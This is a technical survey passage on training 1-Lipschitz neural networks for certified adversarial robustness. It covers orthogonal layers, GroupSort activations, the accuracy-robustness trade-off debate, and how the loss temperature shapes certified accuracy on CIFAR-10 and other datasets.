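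## From penalties to exact 1-Lipschitz layers, 2018 to 2022

Under an exact constraint, the product bound stays at 1 throughout training, so the certificate can use $L = 1$ directly. But early ReLU networks with bounded norms fitted poorly. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) argues that this happened because such networks can't reach the permitted slope of 1 while remaining properly nonlinear. A network that is flatter than the constraint requires has smaller margins than it could have.

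### Gradient attenuation

Training computes the gradient of the loss backwards, from the output to the first layer. At each layer it multiplies the gradient by the transpose of the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives. In a 1-Lipschitz layer no singular value of that matrix exceeds 1, so the gradient can shrink but can't grow. If each of ten layers multiplies its length by 0.9, the gradient at the input has $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ of its original length. With forty such layers it would have 1.5%, and the first layers would hardly learn.

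Differences between images shrink in the same way going forward through the network, and the margins shrink with them. If the ten layers shrank every direction equally, multiplying the scores by 2.9 would restore the margins. Usually, though, each layer still has some direction with a singular value of 1, so the product bound stays at 1 and doesn't allow this rescaling.

Part of the shrinkage comes from the weights. Spectral normalisation divides a matrix by its largest singular value, which leaves the others below 1, and training does not necessarily raise them. Li and colleagues give the example of maximising $2a+b$ over diagonal matrices with entries $a$ and $b$ and spectral norm at most 1, where the best choice is $a = b = 1$. A gradient step of size $\alpha$ adds $2\alpha$ to $a$ and $\alpha$ to $b$, and normalisation then divides both by the larger entry. The process settles at $a =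 1$, $b = 0.5$, where each division exactly undoes the gradient step. Li and colleagues normalised inside the network instead of after each step, which worked better in practice. Even so, many singular values of the convolution they inspected fell to zero.

The rest comes from ReLU, whose slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The gradient keeps its full length only if every unit that affects the output is positive, in which case ReLU changes nothing and the network is linear. Anil and colleagues proved this more generally for networks with a single output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and activations that are 1-Lipschitz, never decreasing and applied to each number separately. If such a network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear.

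Such a network therefore cannot represent the absolute value $|x|$, which has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. The usual construction is

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

A two-layer ReLU network can compute $|x|$. Its first layer maps $x$ to $(x, -x)$ and its second adds the two resulting numbers, so each layer has norm $\sqrt2$. The product of the norms gives an upper bound of 2 on the Lipschitz constant, although the true constant is 1. Dividing each layer by its norm therefore reduces the function to $|x|/2$.

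On MNIST, Anil and colleagues found signs that networks become less nonlinear when they have to maintain their slope. Without a Lipschitz constraint, almost no unit was positive for more than 40% of the training images. With the constraint, units were positive much more often, and in the worst case about 10% of them were positive for every image and so did no nonlinear processing. A ReLU network with a maximum allowed Lipschitz constant of 10 reached only about 8. Anil and colleagues say it is unclear how all this affects what the network can represent.

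### GroupSort and orthogonal weights

Their remedy was an activation that sorts. GroupSort divides a layer's outputs into groups and puts the numbers within each group in order. With groups of two it is known as MaxMin and maps $(a, b)$ to $(\max(a,b), \min(a,b))$. Reordering numbers changes neither the length of the vector nor the length of the gradient, but the operation is nonlinear because the order depends on the input. MaxMin produces the absolute value without any loss:

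$$x \;\to\; \frac{(x,\,-x)}{\sqrt2} \;\to\; \frac{(|x|,\,-|x|)}{\sqrt2} \;\to\; \frac{|x|+|x|}{2} = |x|.$$

The first and last steps are matrices of norm 1, and MaxMin is the step between them.

The weights must preserve the gradient too. Anil and colleagues proved that if a norm-constrained network has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, each weight matrix can be replaced with an orthogonal one, whose singular values all equal 1, without changing the function. To make the weights orthogonal, they ran two or three steps of Björck orthogonalisation in every forward pass during training, and fifteen or more once training was over. Parseval networks had applied a much weaker form of the same step to the stored weights between updates.

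One of their experiments separates the effects of the activation and the weights. It estimates the Wasserstein distance between real and generated MNIST digits, which is the largest difference in average output that any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output can produce between the two sets of images. Each trained network gives a lower bound on this distance, so a higher value is better. ReLU with spectral normalisation reached 0.95. Switching only to MaxMin gave 1.36, switching only to Björck weights gave 1.40, and both together gave 2.16. Each change alone achieved little more than a third of the joint gain. However, the task favours these layers because the best possible function has slope 1 almost everywhere, which a classifier doesn't need.

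Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output. Their proof applies to networks that limit the sum of absolute weights in each row, and they left the spectral-norm case open. The theorem against ReLU covers only plain stacks of layers. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with skip connections can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a bounded region. Brau and colleagues know of no such result for several outputs, the case that matters for multiclass classification.

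### Orthogonal convolutions

These experiments used fully connected layers. Making the reshaped kernel orthogonal does not make a convolution orthogonal, because the patches overlap. Three methods published between 2019 and 2021 make the convolution itself orthogonal, and all of them use a parameterisation. The optimiser adjusts unconstrained parameters, and on every forward pass a fixed formula converts them into weights that make the convolution orthogonal.

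Li and colleagues introduced Block Convolution Orthogonal Parameterization (BCOP) in 2019. It assembles a large kernel from pieces two pixels wide. Each piece uses a symmetric projector, a matrix with $P = P^2 = P^\top$, which keeps the part of a vector that lies in some subspace and deletes the rest. The kernel $[P \;\; I-P]$ takes the part $Pv$ from one pixel and the complementary part from its neighbour. Every pixel's vector splits into two perpendicular parts that move to different places, so the total length stays the same. Larger kernels alternate vertical and horizontal pieces, each with its own projector. A 3-by-3 kernel has two of each:

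$$W = H \,\square\, V_1 \,\square\, U_1 \,\square\, V_2 \,\square\, U_2.$$

Here $H$ is an orthogonal matrix that mixes the channels, $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the vertical pieces, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the horizontal ones, and $\square$ merges two successive convolutions into one kernel. Each extra pixel of kernel width adds one vertical and one horizontal piece. Each projector is $RR^\top$, where $R$ has orthonormal columns, half as many as there are channels. A 3-by-3 kernel needs five orthogonalisations, one for $H$ and one for each of the four $R$ matrices.

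A training step on the larger of Li and colleagues' two networks took 0.138 seconds with BCOP and 0.041 seconds with ordinary convolutions. Training produces an ordinary kernel that can be stored. BCOP cannot express every orthogonal convolution. The set of orthogonal convolutions is also split into disconnected pieces, and gradient steps can't move between them. For 2-by-2 kernels and $n$ channels there are at least $2(n+1)^2$ pieces, or 2,178 for 32 channels. Li and colleagues proved that doubling the channels puts every convolution of the form above in a single connected piece, but it also quadruples the number of parameters.

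Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, started from skew-symmetric matrices, those with $A^\top = -A$. Any square matrix $B$ yields one as $A = B - B^\top$. The Cayley transform then gives

$$Q = (I-A)(I+A)^{-1}.$$

The transpose of $I-A$ is $I+A$, and the two commute, so all the factors in $Q^\top Q$ cancel and leave the identity. For example,

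$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ -1 & 0\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{gives}\quad Q = \begin{pmatrix}0 & -1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

a quarter turn. For a convolution, the method first applies a Fourier transform, after which the convolution is a separate small matrix for each frequency, and it uses the formula on each of these matrices. A 32-by-32 feature map requires 1,024 of them, each with as many rows as there are channels, and the inverses dominate the cost. In practice a Cayley layer took between half and four times as long as BCOP. Its output had the same length as its input to within one part in 100,000. The formula cannot produce matrices with an eigenvalue of −1, and the convolution has to wrap around the image edges.

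Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, used the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix, which is also orthogonal:

$$\exp(A)\,x = x + Ax + \frac{A^2x}{2!} + \frac{A^3x}{3!} + \cdots$$

For the matrix $A$ above, the result is a turn by one radian, or 57 degrees. For convolutions, subtracting a kernel's transpose (the kernel flipped in both directions, with input and output channels swapped) from the kernel makes the convolution skew-symmetric. The series can then be computed by applying the convolution repeatedly, without writing out the large matrix. Stopping after $k$ terms causes an error of at most $\|A\|_2^k/k!$. In their trained networks the norm stayed below 1.8, so the twelve terms they used for evaluation leave an error of at most 0.0000024 per layer, and forty such layers together have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.0001. During training they used six terms,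 for which the error bound is almost 5%.

A 20-layer network trained in 77 seconds per epoch, compared with 170 for BCOP. Prediction is slower, because each layer applies its convolution eleven times and no single stored kernel can replace the series.

### Exact bounds without exact orthogonality

Two designs from 2022 keep the constant at or below 1 but let some singular values fall short of it. Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) rescale each column of a free matrix $\theta$ separately. In the notation of Brau and colleagues,

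$$W = \theta D^{-1/2}, \qquad D_{ii} = \sum_j |\theta^\top\theta|_{ij},$$

where $D$ is diagonal. Each diagonal entry of $D - \theta^\top\theta$ equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. A symmetric matrix with that property has no negative eigenvalues, so $\|Wx\|_2$ never exceeds $\|x\|_2$. The bound needs no iteration and so cannot suffer from stopping too early.

Qian and Wegman had used similar row sums, but they divided the whole matrix by the square root of the largest sum. For a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0.5, their rule gives 1 and 0.25, while AOL gives 1 and 1. AOL produces an exactly orthogonal matrix when the columns of $\theta$ are perpendicular. Otherwise, it attenuates some inputs. The example matrix of the previous section, with singular values 1.342 and 0.447, ends up with singular values 1 and 0.333, the same as under spectral normalisation.

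Meunier and colleagues' convex potential layers (CPL) build the activation and a skip connection into the formula:

$$f(x) = x - \frac{2}{\|\theta\|_2^2}\,\theta^\top\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta x+b).$$

The Jacobian of this layer is $I - 2\,\theta^\top S\theta/\|\theta\|_2^2$, where $S$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. The eigenvalues of $\theta^\top S\theta$ lie between 0 and $\|\theta\|_2^2$, so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1. With a single input, $\theta = 1$ and $b = 0$, the layer computes $x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = -|x|$, so ReLU with a skip connection can produce the absolute value with slopes of ±1. CPL requires the spectral norm of $\theta$, and an underestimate would push the Lipschitz constant above 1.

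### GloRo and the abstain class

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson's GloRo networks (2021; the name stands for "globally robust") use no special layers. Like Lipschitz-margin training, GloRo computes a bound $L$ for the current weights and builds it into the loss. If $y$ is the class with the highest score, the method adds one more output, which stands for "abstain":

$$F_\perp(x) = \max_{j\neq y}F_j(x) + \sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon.$$

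The score of class $y$ exceeds the abstain score exactly when its margin exceeds $\sqrt2\,L\,\varepsilon$, which is the condition for a certificate at radius $\varepsilon$. With $L = 2$, a radius of 36/255 and top scores of 2.0 and 1.5, the abstain score is 1.9, so the network returns its prediction with a certificate. At a radius of 0.25, the abstain score would be 2.2, and the network would abstain.

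Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the outputs, so the loss penalises an image without a certificate much as it does a misclassified one. As in Lipschitz-margin training, the gradient also passes through $L$. The method avoids the extra computation of orthogonalisation, but its guarantee depends entirely on the computed $L$, and a later audit found exploitable errors in the reference code.

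### Penalty against constraint

A plain penalty on $L$ lacks this link to the certificate because it lowers the bound whether or not any image benefits. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, compared such a penalty with an exact constraint on the same small convolutional text classifier. The task was SST-2, classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They used the Levenshtein distance, the number of characters an attacker must insert, delete or replace, instead of Euclidean distance. The penalised models' loss included $\lambda$ times the product bound, while the constrained model divided each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant.

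| Training | Clean accuracy | Verified accuracy | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 86.1% | 0.0% | 449.6 |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 0.001$ | 84.5% | 0.0% | 44.1 |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 79.7% | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 57.3% | 53.2% | 0.1 |
| Exact constraint | 65.6% | 10.7% | 1.0 |

Verified accuracy is the share of sentences whose prediction is both correct and certified, presumably against a change to one character. The figures come from models that measured distances between layers with the $\ell_1$ norm, and two other norms gave the same pattern. A classifier that always gives the more common answer scores 55.7%, so the model with the strongest penalty had learned almost nothing. Its verified accuracy was high because a nearly constant prediction is hard to change. The models with weaker penalties classified well but had practically no certificates.

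The constraint gave a usable result without a penalty strength to tune, but it lowered clean accuracy by 20 points. The comparison is also coarse, because each $\lambda$ was ten times the one before. The bound fell from 6.9 to 0.1 between the last two values, so one in between might have done better. The models had only one convolutional layer, so small excesses could not build up over many layers.

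In the main experiments, which used a much higher learning rate, the constrained model had a clean accuracy of 69.7% and a verified accuracy of 18.7% for one changed character. Trying every possible one-character change showed that 45.2% of its predictions were both correct and safe. The certificate missed more than half of these, so the bound can be loose even when the constraint is exact.

### Converting a convolutional network

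Making an image classifier 1-Lipschitz requires replacing or removing every part that can stretch distances. Li and colleagues describe the changes in detail, as do Trockman and Kolter, and both groups trained the resulting networks from scratch.

One of the layers above replaces each convolution, and MaxMin replaces ReLU. Li and colleagues show that zero padding is incompatible with an orthogonal kernel wider than one pixel, so their convolutions wrap around the edges of the image. Convolutions that skip positions to shrink the image also need replacing. Both groups used invertible downsampling, which moves the four pixels of each 2-by-2 block into four channels at a single position. This preserves every distance because it only rearranges numbers.

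Batch normalisation must be removed because it can multiply features by large factors. Orthogonal layers partly compensate for its absence by keeping the signal and the gradient at a steady size. Average pooling can stay, but its usual form has a Lipschitz constant below the allowed 1. Averaging a 2-by-2 window multiplies four values by ¼ each, and a row of four such weights has length ½. If the windows don't overlap, the layer therefore has a constant of ½, and multiplying its output by 2 raises the constant to 1. For a $k$-by-$k$ window the factor is $k$.

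Skip connections are harder to keep. The sum $x + f(x)$ doubles every distance if $f(x) = x$. The average $\tfrac12(x + f(x))$ is 1-Lipschitz if $f$ is, but it outputs zero for every input if $f(x) = -x$. It preserves the gradient only where the Jacobian of $f$ is the identity, so a block that preserved it everywhere could only add a constant to its input. Li and colleagues therefore left skip connections out. Trockman and Kolter used $\alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)x$, with $\alpha$ learned between 0 and 1, but could not improve certified accuracy with these residual networks.

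One option for the last layer is an orthogonal matrix, which makes the score vector 1-Lipschitz and gives a certified radius equal to the margin divided by $\sqrt2$. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead divided the matrix by the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. This makes every difference between two scores 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, so the certified radius is the margin itself. The two choices certify the same radii when the class vectors are perpendicular and of equal length, and the second certifies larger radii when the vectors are closer together.

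### CIFAR-10 results up to 2021

The table gives clean accuracy and certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. Later networks with more capacity and more data improved on these results. The "Large" network has four convolutional and three fully connected layers. Its reshaped-kernel version makes the reshaped kernel orthogonal and then divides by the worst-case overlap factor. The first row is from Eric Wong and colleagues (2018), who trained against a bound from a relaxed verification problem instead of constraining the Lipschitz constant.

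| Network | Measured by | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network, relaxed verification | Wong and colleagues | 61.20% | 51.96% |
| Fully connected, orthogonal with MaxMin | Li and colleagues | 62.60% | 49.97% |
| Large, spectral normalisation | Li and colleagues | 67.51% | 53.64% |
| Large, BCOP | Li and colleagues | 72.16% | 58.26% |
| Large, spectral normalisation | Trockman and Kolter | 71.69% | 55.71% |
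| Large, reshaped kernel | Trockman and Kolter | 74.47% | 57.50% |
| Large, BCOP | Trockman and Kolter | 75.11% | 58.29% |
| Large, Cayley | Trockman and Kolter | 75.33% | 59.16% |
| 20 convolutions, BCOP | Singla and Feizi | 69.84% | 52.10% |
| 20 convolutions, skew orthogonal | Singla and Feizi | 76.43% | 61.92% |
| 40 convolutions, BCOP | Singla and Feizi | 60.17% | 38.87% |
| 40 convolutions, skew orthogonal | Singla and Feizi | 71.63% | 54.36% |

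Orthogonal convolutions beat spectral normalisation by 2.6 to 4.6 points of certified accuracy in the two studies that tested both. Their margin over the reshaped kernel, which is not orthogonal as a convolution, was under two points. Training details mattered about as much. The same BCOP network gained three points of clean accuracy when Trockman and Kolter retrained it, while its certified accuracy barely changed. They chose each learning rate by its test accuracy, which may make their figures slightly too high. When they lowered the permitted Lipschitz constant of the Cayley network from 1 to 0.85, it lost a point of clean accuracy and reached 59.99% certified accuracy. They suspected that precise control of the constant matters more than orthogonality, at least in networks this shallow.

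Depth did not help much either. BCOP deteriorated quickly beyond 15 convolutions, and skew orthogonal networks reached their best certified accuracy at 20, even though preserving the gradient should have made deep networks trainable. Singla and Feizi point out that BCOP gives no guarantee on its approximation error and has to keep many matrices orthogonal during training, which is a hard optimisation problem.

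Singla and Feizi also put their orthogonal convolutions into an ordinary ResNet-18, which isn't 1-Lipschitz because of its plain skip additions. It reached 94.24% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95.10% with standard convolutions, so orthogonal convolutions alone lowered accuracy by less than one point. The 1-Lipschitz networks in the table are at least 18 points behind that ResNet, and most of this gap must come from the other parts of the conversion, the architecture or the training.

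## Whether the constraint itself costs accuracy: the debate of 2018 to 2022

The accuracy gap of 18 points or more between 1-Lipschitz networks and an ordinary ResNet has several possible causes. High accuracy and robustness may be incompatible for any network. Or classifiers with both may exist, but norm-bounded networks can't represent them or training doesn't find them. Researchers argued for each explanation between 2018 and 2022, often with theorems. Many of these theorems assume an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, who can change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, and don't automatically hold for the $\ell_2$ distance.

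### A distribution on which robustness costs accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p = 0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

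A single weak feature carries almost no information about the label, but the average of all of them has mean $\eta y$ and a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt d$. With $\eta = 3/\sqrt d$, the sign of this average gives the right label more than 99% of the time. Now let an attacker change every feature by up to $2\eta$. That is enough to move the mean of the weak features from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so that they look like those of the other class, while $x_1$ hardly changes. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ then has a robust accuracy of at most

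$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

The reason is that the attack turns common inputs into copies of rare ones. In 5% of clean inputs, $x_1$ contradicts the weak features. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of these wrong, so it must usually follow the weak features when the two disagree. After the attack, they disagree in the other 95% of inputs, and the weak features point to the wrong class. The classifier can get at most a fifth of these right, which limits its accuracy under attack to 19%. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%, and a classifier that uses only $x_1$ has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the data distribution itself.

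Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on real images could raise clean accuracy when the training set was small, especially on MNIST, but lowered it on the full datasets. They offered their construction as a possible explanation.

The conflict is much weaker for an $\ell_2$ attacker. Changing $d$ features by $2\eta$ each takes a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length $2\eta\sqrt d$, which is 6 when $\eta = 3/\sqrt d$, whereas reversing $x_1$ takes a length of only 2. An $\ell_2$ attacker with a radius of 0.5 can shift the average of the weak features by only half a standard deviation, so the classifier that uses this average keeps 99.4% accuracy.

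### How far apart the classes are

The two classes overlap in that construction. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the classes in standard image datasets do not overlap. They call a distribution $r$-separated if points of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart. The table gives the distances they measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Its last two rows leave out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

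| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Smallest distance between classes, training images | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Every distance is more than twice the attack radius. In that case a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, and Yang and colleagues wrote one down. It scores each class by how close the image is to it:

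$$F_k(x) = -\,\mathrm{dist}(x, \text{class } k).$$

An image of class $y$ has distance 0 to its own class and at least $2r$ to every other. A perturbation shorter than $r$ changes each distance by less than $r$, so class $y$ remains the closest. The theorem is stated for local Lipschitz constants, which hold only near the data. But the distance to a set is 1-Lipschitz everywhere, so each score also satisfies the global bound.

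These measurements don't settle the matter for the $\ell_2$ radii of 1-Lipschitz networks. A radius of 36/255 requires a separation of 0.282 between classes. Because an $\ell_2$ distance is at least as large as the corresponding $\ell_\infty$ distance, the measurements guarantee an $\ell_2$ separation for CIFAR-10, but only of 0.212. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, had measured $\ell_2$ distances directly. For 95% of images, the nearest image of another class was at least 4.06 away on MNIST and 4.58 on CIFAR-10. Halved, these distances are 2.03 and 2.29, which exceed the usual radii of 1.58 and 0.141. At these radii, class overlap can therefore explain a loss of at most about five points on the measured images.

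Proving that such a classifier exists does not show how to learn it. The classifier above requires the distance from a new image to every possible image of each class. Huster and colleagues used a similar construction, built from the known examples, and expected it to generalise poorly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not the underlying distributions. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) later made the objection precise with a family of distributions. For each distribution, a classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists, and an algorithm can learn a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy. The paper warns that these two facts don't imply that an algorithm can learn a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

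Yang and colleagues blamed the training methods for the loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified 99.84% of the training images correctly but only 83.51% of the test images, compared with 93.81% for an ordinary network. Under attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 50 percentage points lower on test images than on training images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed such gaps. When added to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, dropout raised accuracy under attack from 48.58% to 52.32% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

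### When a few points lie too close

Even if most of the data is well separated, a few points near the other class can create a trade-off. Suppose each input is a single number and classes A and B each make up half the data. Class A has 95% of its points at $-1$ and 5% at $+0.8$, while all of class B's points are at $+1$. Then 2.5% of all the data belongs to class A but lies only 0.2 from class B.

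A classifier with a boundary at $t$ assigns points below $t$ to class A and points above it to class B. The score $f(x) = x-t$ is 1-Lipschitz, and its certified radius $|x-t|$ is the exact distance from $x$ to the boundary.

| Boundary | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.1 | Certified at 0.15 | Certified at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100% | 100% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.82 | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
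| 0.00 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |

Up to a radius of 0.1, half the gap between the classes, there is no conflict. At 0.15, no classifier can certify both the points at 0.8 and those at 1, because that would need a gap of 0.3. The best choice is to give up certifying the 2.5% at 0.8, which limits certified accuracy to 97.5%. Clean accuracy can still be 100%, because a boundary at 0.82 classifies those points correctly.

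At a radius of 0.25, certifying class B requires assigning everything from 0.75 to 1.25 to B, including the A points at 0.8, which lowers clean accuracy to 97.5%. A classifier that keeps 100% clean accuracy can certify only the A points at $-1$, which are 47.5% of the data. This loss of clean accuracy comes from the data and the radius, so a better network or a tighter bound would not remove it.

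### Dividing by the Lipschitz constant

The constraint by itself is a different matter. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022), in *Pay attention to your loss*, start from the fact that a classifier's decision depends only on which score is highest. If a network $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, then

$$f(x) = \frac{g(x)}{L}$$

is 1-Lipschitz and gives every input the same label as $g$. Its clean accuracy is the same, and so is its accuracy under any attack. For every ordinary classifier there is thus a 1-Lipschitz one that is just as accurate.

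Dividing a network's outputs by its Lipschitz constant $L$ does not reduce accuracy, but it does not improve robustness either, because the margins shrink by the same factor as the constant and the certified radii do not change. The division works equally well if $L$ is only an upper bound on the constant, such as the product bound.

For a fixed decision boundary, the signed distance function gives the largest certificates. For two classes, this is a single score equal to the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. It is 1-Lipschitz, and Béthune and colleagues prove that its certified radii are exact. The score $x-t$ in the example is a signed distance function. Larger certificates require moving the boundary, which can reduce clean accuracy.

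Béthune and colleagues tested whether 1-Lipschitz networks can fit complicated boundaries in practice by replacing all the labels of CIFAR-100 with random ones, which a network can only memorise. A 1-Lipschitz network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units reached 99.96% accuracy on the training images. Its accuracy on new images was 1%, the level expected by chance with 100 classes. The result shows that the constraint does not in general prevent a network from fitting its training data, but the experiment did not test how well such networks generalise from real labels.

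### How the loss sets the trade-off

If 1-Lipschitz networks can represent accurate classifiers, training must explain why they so often end up less accurate. Béthune and colleagues trace part of the problem to a setting of the loss that most users leave at its default. For two classes with labels $y = \pm1$ and a single 1-Lipschitz score $f$, the certified radius is $|f(x)|$, and $yf(x)$ is positive when the prediction is correct. Cross-entropy with temperature $\tau$ is

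$$\log\big(1+e^{-s\,yf(x)}\big), \qquad s = \frac1\tau.$$

(Béthune and colleagues call the multiplier $s$ itself the temperature, the reverse of the usage in distillation.) The usual default is $s = 1$.

An ordinary network can change $s$ by itself, because larger weights multiply its scores. Béthune and colleagues proved that its cross-entropy on the training set can approach zero only if its Lipschitz constant grows without limit. In an ordinary MNIST network, the largest spectral norm grew fivefold over 25 epochs while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%. A 1-Lipschitz network can't enlarge its scores in this way, so the user has to choose $s$.

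The choice determines which images influence training. The loss pulls on each score with a strength of

$$\frac{s}{1+e^{s\,yf(x)}}.$$

With $s = 1$, the pull is 0.50 on an image at the boundary and 0.43 on a correctly classified image with a radius of 0.3. Training therefore keeps enlarging the radii of images that are already safe, even if this misclassifies a few others. With $s = 32$, the pull on the image with a radius of 0.3 is less than a thousandth of the pull at the boundary, so training focuses almost entirely on images that are misclassified or nearly so. As $s$ approaches zero, minimising the loss becomes equivalent to maximising the average of $yf(x)$, in which large radii on some images can outweigh errors on others.

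Another way to influence the boundary is to subtract a margin offset $m$ from the score of the correct class:

$$\log\big(1+e^{-s\,(yf(x)-m)}\big).$$

Lipschitz-margin training uses an offset of this kind, set to the margin that the desired radius requires. The hinge loss,

$$\max\big(0,\ m-yf(x)\big),$$

ignores an image as soon as its certified radius reaches $m$. The hinge-Kantorovich–Rubinstein (HKR) loss, which Mathieu Serrurier and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds a reward for radii beyond $m$:

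$$-\,yf(x)+\alpha\,\max\big(0,\ m-yf(x)\big).$$

A large $\alpha$ makes it behave like the hinge loss, and $\alpha = 0$ leaves only the average radius.

In the one-dimensional example, the score $x-t$ minimises both cross-entropy and the hinge loss, and only the boundary $t$ depends on the settings.

| Loss | Boundary | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.15 | Certified at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
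| Cross-entropy, $s = 1$ | 0.053 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Cross-entropy, $s = 16$ | 0.780 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Cross-entropy, $s = 24$ | 0.830 | 100% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Cross-entropy, $s = 64$ | 0.877 | 100% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Cross-entropy, $s = 64$, offset 0.15 | 0.804 | 100% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Hinge, $m = 0.15$ | 0.850 | 100% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Hinge, $m = 0.25$ | 0.750 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |

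With the default $s = 1$, the classifier misclassifies the A points at 0.8, although a 1-Lipschitz function could classify them correctly. It gets them right only when $s$ exceeds about 18. At $s = 16$, the boundary is too close to B to certify it at 0.25 but has not moved far enough to correct the errors. The hinge loss gives the best possible result at the radius set by $m$. If $\alpha = 0$, the HKR loss is the same wherever the boundary lies here, because shifting it adds as much to the radii of one class as it takes from the other.

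The same pattern appears on CIFAR-10, where Béthune and colleagues trained one 1-Lipschitz architecture with different multipliers. The accuracies are low partly because they used no data augmentation (random changes to the training images).

| Multiplier $s$ | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 25.5% | 13.1% |
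| 2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 33.0% | 23.1% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 36.2% | 29.3% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 34.8% | 30.4% |
| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 33.5% | 29.7% |

The network and the constraint are the same in every row, yet clean accuracy varies by 22 points. The best multiplier falls from 2 at a radius of 36/255 to 0.5 at 108/255. Raising $s$ from 4 to 8 gains less than a point of clean accuracy but loses 12 points of certified accuracy at 36/255. The certificates also become looser at high multipliers. With $s = 8$, accuracy under a projected gradient attack at 36/255 is 22 points above certified accuracy, compared with 5 points at $s = 1$.

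In a second set of CIFAR-10 experiments, Béthune and colleagues used data augmentation and plotted certified accuracy at 36/255 against clean accuracy for cross-entropy, hinge and HKR losses. Changing the parameters of each loss traded clean accuracy against certificate size. With well-chosen parameters, a small convolutional network reached 88.2% clean accuracy without skip connections, batch normalisation or dropout. The best clean accuracy among the certified networks of 2019 to 2021 in the previous section was 76.43%, but those networks were trained for certificates, and choosing parameters for clean accuracy alone sacrifices some certificates.

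The effect of the multiplier $s$ also depends on the units of the input, so a value taken from one training recipe can be far off in another. In the second set of experiments, pixel values ran from 0 to 256 instead of 0 to 1. A 1-Lipschitz network can then produce scores 256 times as large, which has the same effect as multiplying $s$ by 256.

The position on the curve seems to depend on the final setting, not the path of training. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey clothing images, two networks began with multipliers of 1 and 4 and both ended at 2. Their validation accuracies were 77.5% and 77.2%, and they gave the same answer on 93.5% of the images. Larger networks improved both accuracy and certificates, so the loss determines a network's position on the curve, but the curve itself also depends on network size.

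The loss affects how many images get certificates, even when accuracy is almost perfect. In the random-label experiment, cross-entropy with $s = 256$ gave certificates at 36/255 for 38.2% of the training images. The HKR loss, with $m$ set to 36/255, gave them for 91%, with an accuracy of 99.8%.

### Weak networks under norm penalties

The rescaling argument was partly a reply to Huster and colleagues, who had found that norm-bounded networks performed far below what the distances between classes allow. They trained an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 ReLU units and penalised the product of its two layer norms. A stronger penalty enlarged the certified radii at first, but it lowered clean accuracy and eventually stopped improving the certificates. Adding layers helped only slightly. The results were about as weak on the training images, and extra capacity and longer training made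 little difference. These networks were underfitting, whereas the adversarially trained networks of Yang and colleagues fitted their training images almost perfectly but failed on new ones. Dropout and other methods for improving generalisation address only the failure on new images.

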